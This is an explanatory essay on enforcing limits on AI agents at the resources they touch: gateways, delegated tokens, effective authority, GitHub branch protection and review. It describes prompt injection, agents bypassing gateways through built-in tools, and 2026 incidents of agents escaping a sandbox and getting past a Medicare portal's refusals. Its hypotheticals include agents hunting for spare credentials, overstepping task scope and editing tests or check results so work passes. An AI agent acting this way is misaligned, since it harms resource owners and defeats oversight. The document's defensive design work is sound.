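# Resource-side safeguards for AI agents: branch protection, row-level security and compensating transactions

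## Where an agent's action can be checked

Resource-side safeguards are rules that an external system enforces on every request it receives. For example, a code host can refuse a change that no second person has approved, a database can withhold some rows from an account, and a payment ledger can reject a refund larger than the original payment. Engineers built these rules for human users and ordinary programs, but the rules now also apply to AI agents, which send requests to the same systems.

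An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, commands or programming interfaces (APIs). The model itself produces only text, including tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments. A surrounding program, the runtime, executes each call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Nothing outside the model changes until the runtime executes a tool call. A check must therefore stop a bad action at the runtime, or somewhere between the runtime and the system that would carry it out.

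An online shop might run a refund agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders in a database and posts refunds to a payment ledger. The agent also fixes bugs in the refund page's code, which is stored on a code host. The database, ledger and code host are resources, meaning external systems that hold something of value and receive the agent's requests. Each requires a credential, which is a token, key or login that it accepts as proof of who is making the request. A credential's scope is the set of actions and objects it permits.

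### One refund, three places to refuse it

A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the order, finds the complaint fair and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. This request can be checked at up to three enforcement points, which are places where a system allows or refuses a request before it takes effect.

An agent's action can first be checked in the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent's own code and commands run. The sandbox can stop a process from opening a file, starting another program or contacting a network address. For the refund, it mainly controls whether the process can connect to the ledger. Once the shop allows that connection, the sandbox can do little more, because a refund of £40 and one of £4,000 go to the same address. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani,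 Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a sandbox may stop a command that wipes a disk but cannot determine whether an email or a file transfer belongs to the user's task.

The next place to check an action is a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one in detail. The runtime submits each tool call to the gateway, which identifies the user who sent the last verified message in the session. Before returning a verdict, the gateway checks whether that user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments stay within set limits and whether the calls are coming too fast. The shop could use such a gateway to keep refunds under £50 and to accept them only in sessions that its support staff opened.

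The ledger is the last place where the agent's action can be checked. It checks that the credential is genuine and that its scope covers refunds. It then checks its own records to see whether the customer paid at least £40 for the order and whether someone has already refunded it. These records are authoritative, and the ledger can apply the same rule to requests that arrive by any route.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to check an agent's action, including several points between the model and the resource instead of a single gateway. They consistently find that the closer a check is to the resource, the more power it has to enforce its decision, but the less information it has about the task. The comparison for the refund agent is as follows.

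| Enforcement point | Information it has | Information it lacks | How a request gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Process, file, network address | What the request means to the shop | Through any address that the sandbox allows |
| Gateway | Tool, arguments and earlier calls sent through it; the user and task, if the runtime supplies them | Calls that take another route; hidden effects of a tool | Through a built-in tool or a credential that reaches the ledger directly |
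| Resource | Account behind the credential, the request, its own records | The task, the conversation, calls to other resources | With a credential whose scope covers the unwanted action, or after a change to the rule |

### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that control access to information. The third, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, so a single unchecked path defeats it. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls this principle the core of access control today. Saltzer and Schroeder also explain that preventing all unauthorised use is hard because, to prove a system does so, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

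Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one action by an agent may set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. Posting a refund, for example, might also send an email and change a stock count. Checking the first call leaves these later effects unchecked unless the systems that carry them out make their own checks.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt telling the shop's agent never to refund more than £50 without asking a manager is not an enforcement point. The model that reads the prompt also proposes the refund, and enforcement needs an independent control that can deny the call. They acknowledge that safety training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. But training and instructions only make compliance probable, and nobody can verify them against every text an attacker might write.

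Because the agent reads customers' messages, an attacker can hide instructions in one, a technique known as prompt injection, and try again after each failure. If one malicious message in fifty worked and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Kodathala tested whether 15 models would refuse eight attacks adapted from recorded agent failures, running each attack five times and counting a failure if the model emitted the dangerous call even once. The 14 models that completed the set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. With only eight attacks, each one moves a score by 12.5 percentage points, so the order of the models means little, but the spread is still wide enough to matter.

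With the gateway's policy in place, no dangerous call got through for any model. Kodathala concedes that this result is limited, because the test policy forbade the tools that the attacks needed. Still, the outcome for those tools no longer depends on which model the shop uses.

Saltzer and Schroeder excluded from their definition of protection any feature that can only prevent mistakes, and warned against calling a system secure because it has such features. The £50 instruction in the prompt fits that description rather well. It will prevent many mistakes, and the shop should probably keep it.

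### What a gateway adds, and what it depends on

The argument for checking actions before they reach the resource is mainly that an earlier check can use more context. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. A check at the mail service has only the valid credential and the external recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message leave. A guard that follows the agent's steps and records which text led to which call can refuse this message and still allow mail that the user asked for. A gateway has the same advantage only to the extent that the runtime passes that record on.

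A gateway can also establish which person is behind a request. Kodathala's design ties each tool call to a cryptographically signed user message. The full design blocked all nine recorded failures in a test, while a rival design that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. Kodathala rebuilt the rival design's logic for this comparison and did not run the original code. In the other five failures, an impostor asked for something the real owner was entitled to ask for, so a rule about the action alone had to allow both or block both. The shop's ledger has the same problem if all refunds arrive under one shared agent account.

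Other gateway successes do not require such context. In the banking part of AgentDojo, a public test of agents under attack, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven calls that served the attacker because its policy allowed payments only to known payees. Kodathala notes that any deterministic check with the same list would have stopped them. A bank could keep that list itself. The list also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

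All of this assumes that the call goes through the gateway. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway, even without an attack. The shop would have the same problem if the ledger's key were stored in a file inside the sandbox. The agent could then post a refund with one shell command, and the gateway's £50 limit would not apply.

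Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A script can flag overlapping tools in the runtime's configuration. A locked-down network can make the gateway the agent's only way out. Or the gateway can hold the credentials and add them to a call only after allowing it. The last remedy works because the ledger rejects any call without the key, so the resource's own rule enforces the gateway's decision.

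*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design it calls "non-bypassable". The system rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, checks it against a policy and the current state of the system, and then permits, defers or denies it. If the service fails, the action does not go ahead. The executor, the program that carries out the action, must reject anything without a signed permit.

Fatmi tested this on a single workstation, with an executor built to require the permit. None of 10,000 direct tool calls succeeded, and neither did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action. Fatmi also reports coverage, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, of 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. By that definition, about 13 and 7 attempts in 10,000, respectively, would have executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes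 these shortfalls to injected probes and malformed requests, which is consistent with the zero successes only if the measure also counts attempts that the executor blocked.

Fatmi's assumptions matter more than the exact figures. The threat model assumes that execution endpoints obey the decisions, and it leaves executors that do not comply out of scope. The paper treats any path around the check as a breach of conformance. "Non-bypassable" therefore describes what a correct installation must achieve, and whoever installs the check must find and close the other paths.

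An outside payment provider is unlikely to check Faramesh permits. Fatmi suggests issuing a narrow credential only after a permit, which again leaves the final refusal to the resource. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms "logically impossible to defeat" can produce false confidence in the whole system, and their warning seems to apply here. Surapani and colleagues recommend layered checks because only a check at the service itself can guarantee that a call that bypassed the others is refused.

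### Preventing an action and recovering from it

An enforcement point acts before an action takes effect. In Fatmi's formal model, a denied or deferred action leaves the system's state unchanged. Recovery is harder because the action has already taken effect. If the ledger has already paid out the £40 refund, the shop can try to take it back with a compensation, a second transaction that counteracts the first. The records then show two movements of money, whereas a refusal would have left none, and the customer may already have spent the refund.

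Some effects cannot be undone. If the agent emails one customer's address to another customer, the shop can revoke the agent's credential to prevent the next such email, but the recipient has already read the first one. Zhou and Zhang point out that neither revocation nor compensation can recall information that has reached a recipient. Logs help to establish what happened, but as Surapani and colleagues observe, monitoring after execution cannot prevent an irreversible effect.

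A request may end in neither a clear refusal nor a clear success, as when the agent posts the refund and the connection times out. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking permission at this point blocks a retry but doesn't reveal whether the first request went through. The shop has to check the ledger, and until it has an answer, it should treat the £40 as possibly spent.

### The purpose does not reach the resource

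When the refund request arrives, the ledger can use its own records, the identity behind the credential and the contents of the request. None of these includes the reason for the refund. Zhou and Zhang give an example of how a user's limits get lost between the policy and the credential. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would also accept a message to Bob.

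The shop could add a field for the agent's reason for a request, but the model would fill it in, and a model misled by a malicious message may well give a misleading reason. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open problem to express a task's limits in a form that a resource can evaluate without trusting the model that produced it. A resource can, however, check a request against a recipient, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and each of these limits reduces the harm that a mistaken purpose can do.

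This problem is older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder considered the biggest complication in a shared computer system to be that the "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user.

An agent can stay within every limit and still lose the shop a lot of money. Suppose the ledger accepts refunds of up to £50 each from the agent's account, and only against a real payment that hasn't already been refunded. The database lets the agent read all orders. A manager asks the agent to deal with three complaints about cracked kettles. The agent finds that 400 customers bought the same kettle, concludes that the shop owes them all money, and posts 400 refunds of £40. The agent has permission for every database read, and the ledger accepts every refund because each is under £50 and is the first against a real payment. The shop pays out £16,000 when it owed £120.

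A daily cap on total refunds would catch part of this. If the cap were £1,000, the ledger would accept 25 refunds and refuse the 26th. The cap has to be a single shared count. In a smaller example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, but the agent hands the job to two helpers that may each buy one, and they buy two. Checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step prevents this. Even then, the cap cannot distinguish 397 mistaken refunds from a real product recall, in which the shop would want to pay all 400 customers quickly.

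A cap doesn't help when the harm comes from combining two resources. Suppose the agent, while fixing the refund page, reads 400 orders with names and addresses to use as realistic test data, then saves them in a public code repository where it is allowed to add files. The database allowed the read and the code host allowed the write, but neither has a record of the other operation.

A gateway on both paths could refuse the second call. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that reject prohibited combinations of actions or track data from one call to the next. These require that someone has specified the combination or that the system can follow the data. Surapani and colleagues looked for a more general mechanism that limits the cumulative use of information to what the original task requires, but found none in the literature they reviewed. Kodathala acknowledges the same gap in aiAuthZ,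 where a series of individually permitted calls can still produce an unwanted outcome.

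## Accounts, tokens and control over the rules

Before the ledger accepts a refund, authentication establishes which account sent the request, usually by checking a credential. Authorisation then determines whether that account is allowed to issue the refund. The ledger can apply different rules to two senders only if it can tell them apart, so if a support worker and the refund agent share a login, both get the same limits.

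The shop can give the agent access through a person's account, a separate account, or a token that names both the agent and the person it works for.

### Three ways to identify an agent

Suppose Dana, who works in customer support, asks the agent to settle a complaint. In the simplest arrangement, the agent logs in as Dana, and the ledger applies Dana's limits and writes Dana's name in its log. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The specification is part of OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account. An impersonation token can expire quickly or cover only some of Dana's rights, but within those rights the ledger cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. If someone later disputes a refund, the log won't show which of them posted it.

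Giving an agent the rights of the person it acts for has an advantage when that person has few rights. The blog post *AI Agents Security* recommends treating a shop's agent as an outsider with the same access as the customer it represents. The agent can read that customer's invoices and the product catalogue, but it has to make any change through the shop's ordinary API, where the usual business rules apply. If a customer persuades the agent to request another customer's orders, the request fails because the agent has no access to them. The post concludes that the agent cannot do any damage that the user could not do alone.

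Commenters objected that a stranger's product review could contain hidden instructions, which the agent would carry out with the customer's rights. One also asked about users with broad rights, such as bank staff. The author replied that a risk to one user differs from a risk to the whole system, which the design limits. That seems right for customers, but it is much less reassuring for Dana, who can refund anybody.

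An agent with its own account can have its own rules. The ledger can cap its refunds at £50 each and £1,000 a day, and the shop can suspend it without locking Dana out. The log separates the agent's refunds from staff refunds, but it no longer shows who asked the agent for them. An account that serves every customer also needs access to every customer's orders, so if the model confuses two customers, the database will still allow the request.

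The third arrangement, delegation, identifies both Dana and the agent in the new token. Under RFC 8693, the program that runs the agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token identifies Dana and the actor token identifies the agent. The request can also state the target service and the scope needed. The server validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy, which may include checking Dana's token for a "may_act" entry that lists who may act for her. It can then issue a new token with Dana as its subject and the agent in an "act" entry. If the program sends only Dana's token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation.

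The ledger can now require that Dana is allowed to refund this order and that the agent is allowed to post a refund of this size, and it can log both names. The standard defines the exchange and the entries but leaves that rule to whoever runs the systems.

| Arrangement | What the resource can enforce | What its log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's account | The person's limits, narrowed by the token's scope and expiry | The person | No separate rule for the agent |
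| Agent's own account | Limits, caps and suspension for the agent alone | The agent | No link to the person who asked |
| Delegated token | Rules that depend on both person and agent | Both, and perhaps earlier agents | Gives no extra protection unless the resource's rules use both names |

If the refund agent passes the job to a second agent, the standard lets the new token list the first one inside the "act" entry as an earlier actor, but Jones and colleagues forbid the receiving system from using earlier actors in its access decision. The ledger therefore cannot use the list to refuse refunds that passed through an agent the shop distrusts, though the list still helps an investigator.

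If the program requests a single token with "read" and "write" access to the order database and the ledger, it is asking for both rights at both services, even if the task only needs to read one and write to the other. Using a separate token for each service avoids this. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Dana's token does not necessarily cancel the agent's. Short lifetimes limit this problem, and the standard's example of a token for a backend service lasts one minute.

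The "act" entry a ledger receives may also not show that the actor is an AI agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the existing specifications provide the parts but no consistent profile, and proposes a common way to represent and classify delegated actors. The proposal is an individual's draft, so for now a shop and its suppliers have to agree among themselves on what these entries mean.

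### The confused deputy

Delegation helps only while the request carries a token that names both parties. But agents often hand work to another program, which then acts under its own rights.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, overwrote the company's billing data. The compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

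The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, with no way to state which one a request relied on.

A build job, a program that automatically compiles and tests code when someone submits it, can cause the same trouble for the shop. The refund agent's credential only lets it add code to its own branch, a separate line of the code's history. The build job also publishes finished versions of the refund page, so it holds the keys to the live website and the ledger. Suppose the agent adds a test that posts a refund to check that refunds work. The test runs with the build job's keys, and the ledger accepts a real refund from a valid account. This can happen without any bad intent on the agent's part, even though its own credential doesn't allow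 it to post refunds.

Hardy considered making the compiler check file names but rejected this because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare then let programs choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there under that authority alone.

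Capabilities would not be enough for the build job because it runs the agent's code, which can use anything the job holds. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, ran its own code on a user's input. The shop should split the build job into one job that tests unreviewed code and holds no valuable keys, and another that publishes code a person has approved. Hardy also noticed that the compiler's code was correct when written and became unsafe only when the company gave it the wider permission. A build job can become unsafe in the same way when someone adds a key to it.

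### Effective authority

The scope of the token that the shop gives the agent is therefore a poor measure of what the agent can do. A better one is its effective authority, the union of what every credential within its reach permits. If the agent can reach credentials c₁ to cₙ, and P(c) stands for the set of actions that credential c permits, then its effective authority is

E = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ).

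A credential is within reach if the agent can read it or can get another program to use it. This includes keys in files, keys in the process's settings, and the keys of any build job that runs the agent's code. It also includes any credential the agent can fetch with the ones it already has, so a token that opens a password store puts everything in the store within reach.

Suppose the shop gives the agent a token for the cracked kettle that permits one refund of up to £40, on one order, for ten minutes. A developer has left the ledger's administrator key in a settings file for a nightly report, and the sandbox lets the agent read that file. The administrator key permits refunds of any size on any order, including the one the token covers. The union of the two credentials' permissions is therefore everything the administrator key permits, so the token's limits do not restrict what the agent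 can do.

The agent might never open the file, but if its task token expires halfway through the job, it may well search for another credential so it can finish, and the ledger will accept the one it finds. Narrowing the task token further wouldn't prevent this, so the shop needs to move the administrator key out of the agent's reach. Similarly, a narrow database token offers little protection if the agent can also reach the database's service key, which may bypass the rules that restrict ordinary accounts to certain rows.

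Even the union of permissions can understate the danger, because it lists each permission separately, and some harms, such as leaking customer addresses into a public repository, require two permissions together.

### Three tests of independence

A resource-side safeguard has to be independent of the agent it restrains. The shop can check this with three tests, which it should apply to everything in the agent's effective authority:

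1. The agent's credentials cannot change the rule.
2. The agent's credentials cannot supply an approval that the rule requires.
3. The rule still holds if the sandbox fails.

Suppose refunds above £50 need a manager's approval, and the agent holds the administrator's token for the ledger. The agent can raise the limit to £5,000, so the rule fails the first test. It probably fails the second too, because an administrator can usually approve a refund directly or create a manager's account to do it. The ledger still enforces the rule on every request, and the log may look orderly, with a valid approval next to each large refund.

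Now suppose the shop keeps the token on the same computer but outside the sandbox. While the sandbox works, the agent cannot use the token, so the rule passes the first two tests. If the agent escapes, it can read the token and change the rule, so the rule fails the third test. Moving the token to a machine that the agent cannot reach, even after an escape, would fix this.

A policy file has to pass the same tests. Suppose a gateway reads the £50 limit from a file in the folder where the agent fixes the refund page. The agent can then change the limit with an ordinary edit, perhaps while tidying settings it mistakes for part of the bug. The shop could move the file to the code host, require a second person to approve any change, and have the gateway load only the approved version. The rule passes the first test if the agent can't merge its own edits, and the second if none of its credentials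 can approve them. To pass the third, the approved file has to reach the gateway by a route that the agent can't alter from outside the sandbox. The ledger also has to refuse refunds that bypass the gateway.

This moves part of the problem to the code host, where someone can change the approval requirement. The same tests apply there and to whatever controls the code host's settings. Final control has to rest with an account that no agent can use.

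### Two breaches in 2026

Sandboxes do fail, so the third test is not too pessimistic. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test sandbox and breached a production environment at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After the escape, only Hugging Face's own defences could still stop the agents, and the breach shows that those failed too.

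OpenAI found a second case when it reviewed its agents' past activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

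Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had refused the agent, which then found a way around the refusals. OpenAI told the government in a notice that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

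The Medicare agent apparently didn't have to escape any containment to reach the portal. Its task required internet research and the portal was open to the public, so a sandbox that allowed the task would probably have allowed the connection too. The receiving system had to distinguish permitted queries from intrusions. On the same morning, one Australian site kept its non-public data from the agent and a second did not. The result therefore depended on more than OpenAI's own controls, though it doesn't prove that the institute's defences were stronger, since the agent may have tried harder at the second site.

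The case also shows a limit of effective authority as a measure. The formula describes what an agent can do when resources enforce their rules correctly, but a flaw in a resource can allow it to do more. The agent needed no credential for the portal, so counting credentials would have given it only the rights of any visitor there. A flaw let its anonymous request use the server's own rights, much as a user of Tymshare's compiler could use the compiler's rights.

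The damage was limited because the portal stored aggregate statistics, and the minister responsible asked for the data to move from this dated system to the government's current open data platform. Detection was slow. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without that email. He also urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound because a site's owner cannot inspect the sandbox of every agent that visits, though OpenAI has an interest in sharing the responsibility.

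### Authority acquired during a task

An agent can also gain authority through a request that every system rightly allows. Suppose the shop asks its agent to rent a small cloud server for testing the refund page. The agent has permission to rent one, and the price is within budget. But the server comes with an administrator's role on the shop's whole cloud account, so the agent can now administer the entire account, although nobody approved that.

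Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that rules based only on purchase records cannot reliably distinguish a harmless server from an overpowered one, because the records for both can be identical. The amount spent is also a poor guide to how much access an agent has. An agent can open four free accounts when the task allows one, and a refund returns the price of a service without cancelling the credential that came with it.

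The design separates getting a resource from being allowed to use it. The agent proposes the purchase, and a broker, a trusted program outside the agent, reserves the budget and sends the request. Whatever comes back is quarantined so that the agent cannot use it. The broker then asks the provider what the resource can do, and activates it only if the answer fits the task's limits. It gives the agent a reference to the resource and keeps the real credential. Each later use needs a single-use permit.

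The activation check covers everything the agent already holds. A limit can therefore allow the agent a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. A list of individually permitted credentials cannot express that rule. Zhu and Wang require the limits to be downward closed, meaning that if a set of holdings is acceptable, so is every subset of it. Splitting a purchase into several orders doesn't get around a limit, because the broker rejects the first order that would take the total over it. A refunded credential still counts toward the limit until the provider confirms that it no longer works.

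The design was tested on 60 constructed sequences of events, called traces, across five kinds of resource, including credentials, computing environments and child agents. All 810 events in these traces produced the intended outcomes. The system accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 of them at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at the moment of use. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 60. Another test passed 18 recorded tool calls to software that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The two harmless cases ran, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start.

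These results show that the implementation follows its own rules in cases its developers designed. The credentials in the traces were inert and no model chose the actions, so the tests did not include an agent looking for a way around the broker. The safety proofs assume that every purchase, credential and protected action passes through the broker, and the tested setup excludes general shell commands and direct network access, the sort of routes that defeated Kodathala's gateway.

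Existing systems also supply little of the evidence that the broker needs. Zhu and Wang checked 32 parts drawn from public specifications and one published benchmark for 39 pieces of information each. The information was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations, and no single part supplied enough to activate a resource. Some cloud providers check one piece of this evidence themselves. Amazon's cloud requires one permission to start a server and another to attach a given role to it, so the shop can already withhold the second from its agent without a broker.

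### One agent, many readers

A delegated token identifies one person, but an agent in a shared channel answers several people at once. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a company chat channel and lets it use the officer's credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent reads salary files that the officer is allowed to see and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

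The file store correctly checked the request against the officer's rights, but it had no information about who would read the answer. Making the request under the analyst's name instead would protect the salaries in this case, but that approach would fail if the officer asked a question in front of the analyst.

Kolhe proposes giving the agent only the rights that every member of the channel has. If the members are m₁ to mₖ, and P(m) is what member m may read, the agent may read P(m₁) ∩ P(m₂) ∩ … ∩ P(mₖ). An authorisation service computes this set before the agent fetches anything and issues a token with just those rights. The file store then refuses access to the salary files, so the model has no secret to leak. Filtering the answer afterwards would depend on recognising the secret however the model worded it.

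Kolhe builds security products for agents at Okta, an identity company. The article's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites four critical vulnerabilities from 2025 as examples of the same pattern. In three of them, an attacker got an agent to send data to an outside address. Limiting the agent to the rights that all members share would not have stopped it from sending out data they could all read. In the fourth, an authentication failure meant that an attacker could impersonate a user with little more than an email address.

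The proposal also has practical drawbacks. In a channel of 200 people, the members may share so few rights that the agent is useless, and a single guest can reduce those rights for everyone. The calculation depends on an accurate list of members and accurate records of their rights, and the file store has to trust another system for the membership list. The agent's memory needs the same restriction, or the agent could repeat in the channel what it read for the officer in private. If the channel shows its history to newcomers, someone who joins on Friday can read an answer that the agent posted on Monday, when the authorisation service had not counted that person's rights.

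## Protected branches and required review

When the refund agent fixes a bug in the shop's refund page, the code host can reject its changes. A commit records one set of changes to a project's files, and a branch is a named line of commits. The version that customers use usually comes from a single branch, often named main. To propose a change, a developer or an agent pushes (uploads) commits to a separate branch and opens a pull request. This is a page that shows the difference between that branch and main and collects comments and approvals. Merging the pull request adds the change to main.

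A code host accepts a change to a protected branch only if the change meets set conditions. On GitHub, a widely used code host, administrators define these conditions in a branch protection rule or a ruleset. Only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the strictest version of each requirement then applies. If the shop's ruleset for all projects requires two approvals and one project's own ruleset requires one, a change to that project still needs two.

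### What GitHub checks before main changes

GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions that can stop the agent from pushing its fix directly to main. By default, nobody can delete a protected branch or force-push to it. A force push can replace a branch's history instead of just adding commits to the end, so the agent could use one to remove a colleague's commits or point main at commits that nobody had approved.

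Administrators have to turn on the other conditions. They can require a pull request, which stops direct pushes but otherwise does little more than record the change. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, this requirement alone doesn't mean that anyone has to approve the pull request. The shop therefore also needs to set a number of required approvals, and only approvals from accounts with write permission count.

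A reviewer can instead request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is away, GitHub lets anyone with write permission dismiss the blocking review. An agent with a general write token could presumably dismiss it too, so the shop should use the setting that limits who can dismiss reviews.

Code-owner review is meant to ensure that a reviewer knows the code, which a required number of approvals can't do alone. A file named CODEOWNERS assigns parts of the project to people or teams, and GitHub can require an owner's approval for any change to their part. The shop could make its payments team the owner of the refund page. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

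According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the code owners file has to be on the branch that the pull request would change. An agent therefore can't avoid review by editing the file on its own branch. But it can propose changes to the file that would apply to later pull requests once merged, so the file itself needs a code owner.

Rulesets offer a similar rule that doesn't depend on a file in the project. Administrators can name up to 15 teams and choose which files each team must review and how many approvals it must give. An agent that can only edit files cannot change these settings. But a pattern that begins with an exclamation mark excludes files that an earlier pattern covered, so a careless exception could take the refund page out of review.

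GitHub can also require status checks, which are results from automatic jobs such as tests. A check passes if its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", so a test that never ran might not block the merge. Unless administrators name the app that has to report a check, any person or program with write permission can set its status, so an agent with a write token could mark a failed test as passed.

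Even an accurately reported test result has limits, because the tests usually come from the same branch as the change and the agent can edit them. It might delete a failing test because it considers the test outdated. A reviewer has to read changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the refund page.

Required checks are strict by default, so a proposed branch must include the latest version of main before it can merge. Under the loose setting, the tests may have run against an older version. If a developer renames the function that posts refunds while the agent's pull request is open, the agent's tests can pass under the old name and the page can break after the merge. A busy project can use a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it.

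GitHub's rule for code scanning, which looks for security flaws, is stricter about missing results than its rule for status checks. It blocks the merge if the scanner finds a flaw above a chosen severity, if the scan is still running, or if nobody has set up the scanner.

### Why an approval must cover an exact revision

An approval records that an account accepted a particular revision of a change. Suppose the refund page sometimes pays twice when a customer double-clicks, and the agent adds 12 lines to prevent this. Ruth, a payments developer, reads and approves them. Another change to the same file then reaches main and conflicts with the agent's version. A colleague asks the agent to resolve the conflict. The agent pushes a commit that combines the two versions but also raises the page's refund limit from £50 to £500, perhaps to make a failing test pass. If Ruth's approval still counts,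 the new limit can reach main without review.

Late commits like this are easy to request. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduces a button that asks its coding agent to resolve a conflict. The agent checks that the build and tests still pass, then pushes the result. Those tests would catch the £500 limit only if someone had written a test for it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could also deliberately add dangerous code after approval and just before the merge.

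GitHub has an optional setting to dismiss stale approvals. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff, which is the set of differences between the pull request's branch and the target branch. If the agent's next commit changes the diff, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves the new version.

The same 12 lines can behave differently when the code around them changes. With this setting, GitHub therefore also dismisses the approval if the merge base, the last commit that the two branches have in common, brings in new changes after the review.

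Under another option, someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. GitHub presents this as a compromise for pull requests that need many reviews, because earlier approvals remain valid. Suppose the shop requires two approvals, and Ruth and her colleague Tom both approve the agent's first version. The agent then raises the limit to £500, and only Ruth approves again. The pull request still has two approvals, although Tom never saw the new limit. GitHub considers it safer to dismiss stale approvals if unreviewed additions are a concern.

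GitHub itself took time to close all the gaps in this protection. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes three changes:

- Users could previously create a merge commit on their own computers, put unreviewed changes in it and push it to a protected branch. GitHub began to reject such a commit unless its contents matched the merge that GitHub would have made.
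- The setting for stale approvals began to dismiss approvals when the merge base changed after a review.
- GitHub stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and targeted the same branch. Previously, a change could reach main even though no single pull request had enough approvals.

Projects that required review before 2023 could therefore have merged code that the required reviewers had not approved.

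### GitHub's rules for its own coding agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, takes a task, writes code in its own environment and proposes the result in a pull request. It must follow the project's rulesets, and GitHub also restricts it to pushing to one branch, either a new one for the task or the branch of an existing pull request where someone asked for its help. The agent cannot run Git commands directly, approve a pull request or merge one. Since September 2026, however, administrators can let Copilot's separate review feature supply a required approval (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

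Only people with write permission can give the agent a task, and GitHub hides everyone else's comments from it. On a public project, this prevents a stranger from instructing the agent by leaving a comment. A person with write permission could still paste in malicious text by mistake.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a person asks the agent for a pull request, their approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it. Otherwise, a developer who could not approve their own code could ask the agent to write it and then approve it alone. The same rule applies to a person who creates an automation that starts the agent on a schedule or after an event, because GitHub treats them as responsible for the pull request.

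GitHub applies delegation here by recording both the agent and the person it works for, and using both names in its approval rule. The shop could lose this protection if it connected another agent by giving that agent its own ordinary user account, because the developer who assigned the task could then approve the result as if a colleague had written it.

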